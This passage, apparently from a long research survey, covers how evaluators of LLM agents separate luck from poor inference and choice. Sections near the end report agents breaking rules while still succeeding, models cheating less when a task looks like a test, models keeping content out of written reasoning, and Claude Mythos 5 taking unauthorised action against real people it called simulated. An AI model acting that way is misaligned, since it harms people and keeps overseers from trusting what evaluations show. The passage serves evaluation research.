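A more direct method is to have a program choose actions using an agent's estimates. Vatsa and Eiers's *Bellman Language Models*, which also covers the failed software tests, does this in its small simulated coding job, which has 46 observable states and some hidden variables. The LLM made its estimates from a one-page description. The table compares programs that planned with those estimates, or with better information, against LLMs that chose each move themselves.

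| Who chose the moves | What the choice used | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The true values of the hidden variables | 18.82 |
| Program | A running belief about the hidden variables | 27.9 |
| Program | The observed state and the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Program | The observed state and the LLM's estimated probabilities | 29.94 |
| LLM, after reasoning | The observed state and the description | 32.21 |
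| LLM, quick judgment | The observed state and the description | 32.96 |

The quick judgments took 14.1 minutes longer than the clairvoyant policy. Of those, 9.1 minutes (27.9 minus 18.82) are roughly the value of the missing information. No available move reveals the rest of the hidden facts, so no agent could have saved that time.

Ignoring earlier evidence adds the next 2.0 minutes, from 27.9 to 29.94. The program with the running belief updates it after every move, while the other two use only the current state. The LLM also chose separately for each state, so the fair comparison is with 29.94, not 27.9.

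Replacing the true probabilities with the LLM's estimates added nothing, so any errors in the estimates did not change a move that mattered.

The last 3.0 minutes, from 29.94 to 32.96, are the difference between the best choices given the LLM's estimates and the choices it made. Most of this is probably choice loss. However, the LLM gave its estimates in one pass and its quick judgments in another, so it may not have worked out those probabilities when it chose, which could account for some of the difference.

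Reasoning before each choice appeared to save 0.75 minutes, but the two tests used different models. Claude Opus 5.5 made the estimates and quick judgments, and the older Claude Opus 5 made the reasoned choices. Vatsa and Eiers note that the gap for reasoned choices may therefore be too large.

The LLM's quick judgments matched the program's moves in only 54% of states, but following them took just 10% more time than following the program. Many of the mismatches must have been in states that rarely came up or where two moves were almost equally good. Counting matching moves would have made the LLM's errors look much worse than they were.

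Another program treated the most likely values of the hidden variables as certain. It got stuck repeating moves and took 238.8 minutes per task. Acting on a single best estimate is optimal in some worlds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the standard case, in which the state changes linearly, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty grows with the square of the error. Neither the coding job nor STOCKTAKE is like that. This is another reason why naming the right problem is weak evidence that an agent knows enough to choose well.

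The main weakness of the coding experiment is that Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and Claude models then estimated those probabilities. Their estimates may have been good partly because a related model had invented the numbers. Vatsa and Eiers also designed the list of states to contain what the decisions require, whereas an agent in a realistic task has to work out which facts matter.

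The researchers made a similar substitution in InventoryBench, a stock-ordering test with 1,320 cases, though without an LLM. A published ordering rule scored 0.445, and 0.531 when they gave it their program's beliefs about demand and delivery times. Replacing the rule with their own raised the score to 0.611, and planning over the full set of probabilities raised it to 0.625. Better beliefs added 0.086 and better use of them added 0.094. Those shares might change if the researchers replaced the rule first, since a better rule could gain more or less from better beliefs.

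Deb and Krishnan could make the same substitution in STOCKTAKE by asking a copy of each agent for its probabilities every week and giving them to the reference's planner. That would separate choice loss from inference loss, and the inference loss would include any loss from not knowing the world's true statistics. Both figures would depend on the short list of options the planner considers, and the choice loss could be negative if the agent planned better than the reference.

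## Experiments that hold the decision fixed and vary the luck

The result of a single run of a long simulation depends on both the agent's decisions and its luck. Experimenters can separate their effects by keeping a decision the same and changing only how it turns out. Psychologists first did this to test whether a result changes people's opinion of the decision behind it. AI researchers now use similar designs to study what agents learn from their results.

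### How results affect people's judgments

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. They told the students the odds the decision maker faced, and then how the decision turned out.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave his physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the surgery succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all such pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70.

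The students might have suspected that a real physician would know more than the description said. That suspicion is less likely in another experiment, where a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Students rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

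Baron and Hershey tested one explanation, that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision. This explanation accounted for part of the effect in some cases and none of it in others. They also told students that other staff performed the surgery, then asked them to predict the physician's future competence. A good result raised the prediction by about 3 points out of 100, even among students who said results should not count.

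In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse result. Participants imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card would win each of them $20. An ordinary deck was half red, and a "mystery" deck had an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back and switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but it is a mistake after a red card. If every share of red cards was equally likely at the start, then after a red draw the next card from the mystery deck has a two-thirds chance of being red.

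The participants could have worked this out, but they favoured the student who won. When both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after preregistering their analysis. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could try to rate a success and a failure consistently. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, both large effects for psychology.

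Some of these participants may not have been making a mistake by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight students in their first experiment whether results should count, and seven said they should not. In the replication, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 means that the result should definitely count. Some participants may have thought that "evaluate the decision" included how it turned out. Only 44 participants in the replication said that the result should not count. They still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

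### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable if the judge does not know everything the decision maker knew. Suppose half of all factory agents are careful, stopping the machine after an alarm and running it after a silence, and the other half are careless and always run it. A supervisor learns that an agent ran the machine, but not whether the alarm sounded. The chance that this agent is careless is 62%. If the supervisor then learns that the machine broke down, the chance rises to 83%, because careless agents run faulty machines five times as often as careful agents do. If the supervisor instead learns that the machine worked, the chance falls from 62% to 56%.

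The result helps the supervisor judge the agent only because it is evidence of whether the alarm sounded. If the supervisor already knows that the alarm was silent, a breakdown is no evidence of which kind of agent this is, because both kinds would have run the machine. If the alarm sounded, an agent that ran the machine must be careless, whatever happened next.

Baron and Hershey say people can also legitimately use results to learn the odds. Drawing cards from a deck helps someone estimate how many are red, unless they already know, as they would with an ordinary deck.

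Experimenters who built the world and recorded what the agent saw usually need neither kind of evidence, so they should hide the result from anyone who grades the decisions, including an LLM. *Lessons from Luck* notes that Almeida and colleagues (2024) found much larger hindsight effects in LLMs than in people when both judged legal responsibility.

### Lessons that agents write after a chance failure

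Some agents write themselves lessons after each run and read them before the next. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against repeating that decision. *Lessons from Luck* tests whether this happens in 256 simulated worlds, with a method and analysis fixed in advance.

Each world has a routine task, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. A log shows how often each tool succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one sample world, the better tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would still be the right choice.

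The experiment has three steps:

1. The experimenter writes a script of a previous run, in which an agent uses one of the tools and either succeeds or gets a temporary error. The experimenter decides which, so the result carries no information about the quality of the decision.
2. A model reads the script and writes a lesson. The instructions come from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses different instructions after a success and after a failure.
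3. The same model, in a new session, sees the full log, the previous run's result and one item from memory. It then names the tool it would use first in the next run.

Models that read a lesson drawn from a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, averaged over 11 models. They did so only 0.4% of the time when the lesson was replaced with an irrelevant note or came from a run in which the better tool had succeeded. In all three cases, the models had the same log and knew about the same failure.

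The lesson had this effect only when combined with a reported failure. When a model read the lesson after the better tool had succeeded, it chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. A model with the lesson sees the failure twice, in the report and in memory, and the repetition alone might have had some effect. The experiment did not include a memory item that recorded the failure without advice, which would have tested this.

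In half of the worlds, the log also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. To isolate the lesson's effect, the experimenter subtracted the previous result's effect on readers with the irrelevant note from its effect on readers with the lesson. The difference was 4.2 percentage points in worlds with the statement and 18.1 in worlds without it. Without the statement, it is reasonable to suspect that a tool that has just failed is still broken, so much of the 11.6% may not be clear error. However, the lesson contained no new evidence that the tool was broken. The models could not be certain of this from the prompt, which described the memory only as coming from earlier runs of the task, so they could have treated it as drawing on experience missing from the log.

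Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, whether the better one had succeeded or failed, and with either the matching lesson or the irrelevant note. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 0.047 and 0.031. The other six models showed larger effects, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which each chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

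| Model | Irrelevant note | Standard lesson | Lesson written with one instruction for all results | Lesson written with a note on luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
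| Average of all 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The last two columns show attempted remedies. With the note on luck, the writer was asked to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. With the single instruction, the writer got the same wording after successes and failures, and could say that nothing needed to change. Both remedies helped on average, but neither clearly helped every model. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool slightly more often with the note on luck and slightly less often with the single instruction, but both changes were small enough to be chance.

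ReasoningBank's standard instruction after a failure may be part of the cause. The instruction is to reflect on why the run failed and how to prevent that in future, which implies that something was wrong with the run. In three published examples where a lesson misled the model that read it, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, but the model applied it to its first choice in the next run. The fault in those cases may lie as much in how the model read the lesson as in how it wrote it. The experiment cannot separate the two because each model read only its own lessons. Opus named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons after a chance failure but never went on to choose it, while Grok never named it but chose it 10.5% of the time.

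Lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models given the resulting lesson chose it again 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models given the irrelevant note. The log still showed that the other tool was better, and the lesson may have contained no reason to doubt this. The two scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

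The remedies may have a drawback that this experiment could not detect, because all its failures were temporary and ignoring them was always right. In a world where tools sometimes break permanently, a writer that dismisses single failures as bad luck could be slow to notice that a tool has broken.

### Subtracting luck from a score

When the evaluator knows the odds of each chance event, it is possible to remove much of the luck from a score without replaying anything. Poker researchers developed the method because luck in the cards can hide differences in skill over tens of thousands of hands. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, used hindsight about all the cards to assess how well people played them. White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, then developed a version, called MIVAT, that learns from past games how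 good each situation is. It corrects the score as follows:

corrected score = result + sum over chance events of (E[u] − u)

Here u is an estimate of how much the player will win, made just after a chance event such as the deal of a card. E[u] is the average of the estimates for every card that could have come, weighted by their probabilities. The formula takes points away when a good card makes u higher than E[u] and adds points when a bad card makes it lower.

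Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) extend this method in *AIVAT* and illustrate the extension with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives a private card, and later the dealer turns up a shared card. A player whose card matches the shared one wins. If neither matches, the higher card wins. In their example, the player has a queen and the opponent a king. Both check (decline to bet), and the shared card is a jack. The player checks again, the opponent bets 4 chips, and the player calls (matches the bet) and loses 5 chips in all.

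Suppose the evaluator's rough estimate is that the player with the better hand at the end will win 3 chips. A queen beats a king only if the shared card is the other queen, which is one of the four cards left. The estimate for a queen against a king is therefore ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 3 = −1.5 chips.

| Chance event | E[u], the average estimate over all possible cards | u, the estimate after the actual card | Correction |
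|---|---|---|---|
| The player gets a queen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The opponent gets a king | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| The shared card is a jack | −1.5 | −3 | +1.5 |

The corrected score is −5 + 3 = −2. The estimates blame the cards for 3 of the 5 lost chips.

The correction does not favour anyone on average, even if the estimates are poor. With a queen against a king, the shared card is a jack or a king three times in four, and the correction then adds 1.5 points to the player's score. If the card is a queen, it subtracts 4.5 points. The average is ¾ × 1.5 − ¼ × 4.5 = 0. The correction averages zero for any chance event and any estimates, because the average of u is E[u] by definition. It therefore leaves the expected score unchanged, and a player cannot raise that score by playing to suit the estimates. Better estimates only make the corrected score less noisy.

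In AIVAT, Burch and colleagues add two further corrections for a player whose strategy the evaluator knows. One treats the player's own choices as chance events, because good poker players choose partly at random. Suppose the player's strategy in the final position is to call half the time and fold (give up the hand) half the time. Calling loses 5 chips and folding loses 1, for an average of −3. The player happened to call, so the correction is −3 − (−5) = +2, and the corrected score becomes 0, the same as the estimate before the deal.

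The second addition uses the fact that the opponent could not see the player's card, and so would have acted the same way whatever it was. If the player had called with a jack, it would have matched the shared card and won 5 chips, and a king would have tied. AIVAT averages the results for all the cards the player could have held. In full, its score for a finished hand z is:

AIVAT(z) = Σ π(z′) v(z′) / Σ π(z′) + Σ k(z)

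The sums over z′ cover every version of the hand that would have looked the same to the opponent. For each version, v(z′) is the number of chips won, and π(z′) is the probability that the cards and the player's own strategy would produce it. Each k(z) is a correction for one chance event or one choice by the player, averaged over the same kind of alternatives.

In simulated games of no-limit Texas hold'em, a much larger game, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the score from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1. Correcting only for the cards reduced it to 21.3. The number of hands needed to detect a given difference in skill is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands as the uncorrected score.

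Adjusting for luck can change the apparent winner. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report that it lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand on the raw count. The standard error was 88, so this result was weak evidence of its skill. With AIVAT, it won an estimated 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

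The guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm adjusted the estimates to make the corrected scores from those same 10,000 hands as consistent as possible, and all 14 players appeared to win by more than 2,000 per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By choosing different estimates for each test, they could also make it appear, with overwhelming statistical significance, that every player had won and that every player had lost. Poor estimates can also make the scores noisier, even when the evaluator does not fit them to the results being scored. One set that Kim and Sandholm trained on a small sample of other hands raised the standard error for Pluribus from 88 to 99.

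The same method would work for an LLM agent in a simulated world, where the experimenters know the odds of every random event. To correct for the agent's own choices, they would also need the probability that it takes each action. They could estimate this by asking it to choose many times from the same position.

AIVAT, though, measures a strategy's average result and does not grade individual decisions. In the worked hand, it added 2 chips back to the player's result because the player's strategy called only half the time, and it would have done so even if calling there was a mistake. The luck term in the earlier division of a loss makes no such correction, because it counts only what happened after the agent acted.

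### Luck in the rewards used for training

Luck also affects training. A common method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If random events differ between attempts, an attempt can score above average just because its tools happened to work.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much of the variation in reward comes from chance. The agent, a small model with 2 billion parameters, handled customer requests in a simulated back office. Each tool call that could go wrong had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an error or an out-of-date record. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight schedules of faults and had the agent try the task eight times under each. The luck share is:

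luck share = variance of the average reward between schedules / total variance of the reward

The luck share is 1 if the agent always succeeds under some schedules and always fails under the others, and 0 if it succeeds equally often under every schedule. It was between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training and rose to between 0.44 and 0.53 after 100 training steps. The share can rise even if the world becomes no more random, because a trained agent may vary less in its own behaviour, which leaves the faults to explain more of the difference between attempts.

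The remainder does not measure skill alone. If an agent recovers from a certain fault in half of its attempts, the difference between the successful and failed recoveries is attributed to the agent, although it would not exist without the fault.

Sakib gave all eight attempts at a task the same fault schedule to remove luck from comparisons, using the method of Buffalo and colleagues to match random numbers to events. The schedule no longer adds to the variance of the difference between two attempts. With a luck share of 0.35, that variance falls by 35%.

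In a separate test, the tools worked but the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts. When the grading errors were independent across attempts, 56% of the groups in which all eight attempts were correct still had unequal rewards, so training penalised some correct attempts and favoured others. When each error applied to the whole group, these groups never had unequal rewards.

These fairer comparisons produced only weak evidence of better learning. Sakib trained three pairs of agents with tool faults. Those with shared schedules finished with a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for the others, and did better in all three pairs. But they failed the main test, fixed in advance, which required them to have higher average success over the whole of training in every pair. In one pair, their average was slightly lower. With grader errors instead of tool faults, average success over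 training barely differed.

Sharing the faults has a drawback that may explain some of this. A hard schedule can make all eight attempts fail, and an easy one can let them all succeed. The agent learns nothing from the group when all the rewards are equal, as they were in 52% to 54% of groups with shared faults and about 13% of the others.

Less noise in the rewards does not guarantee less noise in the training updates, the changes to the model's weights. Sakib constructs a simple example in which a shared grading error reduces the variance of reward comparisons by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the updates. When the error occurs, it eliminates the whole group's update, so training alternates between full updates and none. In the back-office agent, however, sharing reduced the noise in the updates by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for grader errors.

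### Successes reached by improper procedure

An agent can also succeed by breaking the rules, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. An airline's agent might give a customer the right refund after inventing a policy to justify it, or complete a booking while quoting a price it never looked up.

If a decision is bad on the evidence but succeeds by chance, repeating it with new random events will show that it usually does worse than the alternative. A corrupt success, in which the agent gets a good result but breaks a rule, can happen every time. Averaging over more runs or subtracting luck will not expose it, because the score does not measure whether the agent followed the rule.

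Cao and colleagues examined successful runs on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They tested three models that are now fairly old. A run counted as clean only if the agent met six conditions:

- It followed the company's policy.
- It described that policy correctly.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
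- It answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the task. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary measure but lower when only successes without violations counted.

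Repeated attempts support treating broken conditions as separate from luck. GPT-5 succeeded in all four of its attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but all four were clean, with no conditions broken, for only 24%. On the other 34%, it reached the right result every time but broke a condition in at least one attempt.

GPT-5 judged whether each run met the conditions. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline runs that it labeled corrupt successes, and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the labels. This check couldn't find violations that GPT-5 had missed, so the true number of corrupt successes could be higher.

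The count also treats every violation alike, so misstating a rule disqualifies a run just as making a forbidden refund does. To include violations when dividing up a loss, an evaluator would have to decide how much loss to assign to each one. A forbidden refund would then count as inference loss if the agent had misjudged whether the customer qualified, and as choice loss if it had judged correctly and made the refund anyway.

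## What the experimenters' ground truth leaves out

An evaluator uses the simulator's odds and costs to work out how much of a loss came from inference, choice and luck. But the agent may not know those odds, may suspect that the factory isn't real, or may care about different costs. The simulator can also contain mistakes.

### Sound reasoning from different odds

An agent that thinks only 12% of machines are faulty will report a 0.35 probability of a fault after an alarm, instead of the 0.63 that follows from the simulator's rate of 30%. The 12% is its prior, the probability it assigns before seeing any evidence, and it may be a reasonable guess if nobody has told the agent the simulator's rate. The agent has updated correctly from that prior, but if it runs the machine, the evaluator still records an inference loss of $23.2.

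*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) draws the same distinction in psychiatry. In the task, people held an offer of 9 to 35 pence and decided how long to wait for 80 pence, at the risk of ending up with nothing. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how quickly that person expected the offers to change, how confident they were that waiting would pay, and how much the difference in money mattered to them. Someone who accepts too early may be reasoning well from a mistaken expectation, and would then need better information about the task rather than help with reasoning.

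This defence can excuse almost any behaviour. Schwartenbeck and colleagues cite theorems suggesting that any behaviour that fits some loss function is optimal under some prior, so an evaluator who allows every prior will never find an error of inference. The agent's knowledge of the evidence limits the defence. Suppose the agent knows how accurate the alarm is and wants to minimise cost. An alarm always makes a fault more likely, so the agent can't justify running the machine after an alarm and stopping it after a silence, whatever fault rate it assumes.

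The simplest remedy is to state the statistics in the prompt, but that leaves only the agent's calculation to test. In a real factory, the agent would also need a sensible idea of how often machines fail. Exact figures can also make a task look like a test.

Experimenters can instead let the agent learn the statistics from experience. The evaluator then needs a prior for those statistics, but the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. In BayesBench's coin task, the exact calculation treats every bias as equally likely, so after 8 heads in 10 flips it gives the next flip a 75% chance of heads. Someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair, as if they had already seen 9 heads and 9 tails, would say 60%. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the two estimates are 75% and 71%. Some of the smaller models stayed close to 50%. In the early flips, this is weak evidence of poor updating unless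 the prompt had ruled out expecting a nearly fair coin.

When neither remedy is practical, the evaluator can score the agent against a range of priors. If any fault rate from 5% to 50% seems reasonable, any report from 0.17 to 0.80 after an alarm is acceptable. This is a lenient test, but checking two reports together is much stricter because, given the alarm's accuracy, the odds of a fault after an alarm should be 16 times the odds after a silence, whatever the fault rate. An agent that reports 0.35 after an alarm should therefore report about 0.03 after a silence. If it reports 0.20 after a silence instead, no fault rate fits both answers. But if the agent may also have its own view of the alarm's accuracy, those two answers are consistent.

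Asking for the agent's estimate before the alarm sounds helps separate wrong starting odds from bad reasoning. An agent that raises its estimate from 0.12 to 0.35 after the alarm started from the wrong odds but updated correctly, while one that goes from 0.30 to 0.35 barely used the alarm. Both lose $23.2 by running the machine, but only the agent that started at 0.30 reasoned badly.

### When the agent suspects a test

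An agent's evidence includes the experiment it is in, which the exact posterior leaves out. Suppose the alarm is silent, so the exact posterior probability of a fault is 0.10 and running the machine costs $9.70 on average. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a test, and that when the alarm is silent in a test, the testers have hidden a fault 80% of the time. Its probability of a fault is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45. It expects running the machine to cost about $45, so it stops the machine for $40. The evaluator records an inference loss of $30.30, even though the agent was right to suspect a test and was mistaken only about how the test was designed.

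Suspecting a test can also change what the agent has at stake. Suppose the alarm has sounded and the agent correctly assigns a probability of 0.63, but it cares only half as much about breakdowns as the factory's owner does. In a factory it thought was real, it would put the expected cost of running the machine at $31.6 and of stopping it at $40, so it would run the machine. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance of a test, in which running the machine after an alarm would bring a reprimand it considers as bad as losing $20. That raises its expected cost of running by $10 to $41.6, so it stops the machine. The evaluator records no loss, although this agent would cost the owner an average of $23.2 per alarm in a factory it thought was real.

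Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models for the British government. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Counts based on what a model writes can be too low, because a model can work things out without writing them down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes more of UK AISI's results. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

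Anthropic therefore also looks at the model's internal activity. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

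In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative, but the effect is large. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour may be partly limited to tasks that look like traps.

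Agents can also notice a simulation when doing routine work. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea reported a joint test of three agents on 12 tasks, such as handling refunds and preparing for new employees. Baek, Noh and colleagues describe the test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. To make the tasks realistic, they masked file paths, adjusted timestamps to fit each story and connected some tasks to a real Slack workspace. They still found behaviour that showed awareness of a simulation.

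Evaluators can grade an agent's belief that it is in a simulation like any other belief. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and described them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined its reasons for calling them simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that a person was an AI because their code repository contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant could have the same file, so the file is not evidence either way. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured a simulation. Random errors would probably have gone both ways, so this fits their hypothesis of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task.

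Correcting the belief did not change what the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person, but it still continued in every run. As with any simulation, a model may recognise that these recreations are not real, and the investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware that it was in a simulation.

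### The cost of realism and disclosure

Making tests more realistic can put real people at risk. UK AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work.

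Experimenters also have less ground truth in more realistic settings. They can't replay a real Slack workspace with the same random events, for example, or calculate the exact odds of what the people in it will write.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the agent can reason and choose well loses little by telling it about the test. The prompt can explain that the factory is simulated and ask the agent to minimise the stated costs. Disclosure works poorly for finding out whether an agent would misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking, because the result shows how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

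To measure how suspicion of a test affects an agent's behavior, experimenters could replay the same moment with and without signs of a test. If the agent acts the same way in both versions, the signs do not affect its grade. But if it already suspects a test in the version without them, the comparison will understate the effect of suspicion.

### Errors in the simulated world

A programming mistake can make the experimenters' posterior wrong. Suppose the alarm sounds for 40% of working machines instead of the intended 20%. The correct probability of a fault after an alarm is then 0.46 instead of the 0.63 they calculated, so an agent that learned the correct value from experience would seem to be off by 0.17. To catch such mistakes, experimenters can run the simulator many times without an agent and count how often each hidden state follows each observation. If 0.63 is right, about 63% of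 the machines that sound an alarm should be faulty.

Experimenters can also be wrong about much more basic facts, such as whether an agent is confined to a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. The models had good reason to believe the testers at first, but what they saw later may have given them reason to stop. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four.

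Errors in tasks and answer keys can hide an agent's ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They found errors in half of the tasks:

- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

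The usual score is the share of tasks that a model gets right in all five attempts. Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average number of tasks passed barely changed, from about 10.4 to 10, so the models almost never passed a faulty task in all five attempts. Removing any 25 tasks that every model fails would have a similar effect on the score, and Kirgis and colleagues looked for errors partly among tasks with very low success rates. The case for removing the tasks therefore depends on their manual check of each one.

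A conflict between the answer key and the policy is especially harmful to separate grading, because an agent that follows the policy fails the task and one that breaks it passes. Such conflicts could explain some of the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found in τ-bench's airline tasks, if the tasks they used contained the same errors.

Technical failures can also look like bad decisions. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran games of Werewolf, in which nine players have secret roles. If a model gives no usable answer, for example because a server is overloaded, their program substitutes a safe legal move. This could make the good side look like worse strategists, because a witch on that side misses her chance to act if her answer fails, while other werewolves can make up for one werewolf's failed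 choice of victim.

Gao and colleagues checked for this problem and did not find it. In their main set of 200 games, no model calls failed and the program substituted a move in only 28 of 11,724 decisions. When they raised the number of simultaneous games or calls eightfold, there were still no failed calls. The good side won 30% of games under the heavier load, compared with 39% under the lighter one, but chance could plausibly explain the difference.

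Without records of this kind, an evaluator would blame the agent for failed calls. Suppose the factory agent always tries to stop the machine after an alarm, but 10% of its calls fail and the program leaves the machine running. The evaluator would attribute an average choice loss of $2.3 per alarm to the agent, even though it made no bad choices.

An LLM that plays a customer adds another risk because it can make up facts. Suppose its instructions are to ask for a refund and do not mention insurance. The agent asks whether the customer bought insurance, the LLM makes up a "yes", and the agent grants the refund. The answer key is based on the customer having no insurance, so the agent fails. If the booking record shows no insurance, the agent should have checked the record. But if the record contains nothing about insurance, the simulated world has no ground truth on that point, and the evaluator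 has nothing to compare the agent's belief with.

Baek and colleagues gave their simulated users extra background on each scenario so that they would make up fewer details, but still found cases where the simulated user swapped roles with the agent. Experimenters could also let the simulated user answer "I don't know", and review any run in which it states something that isn't in its background.

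### Whose costs count

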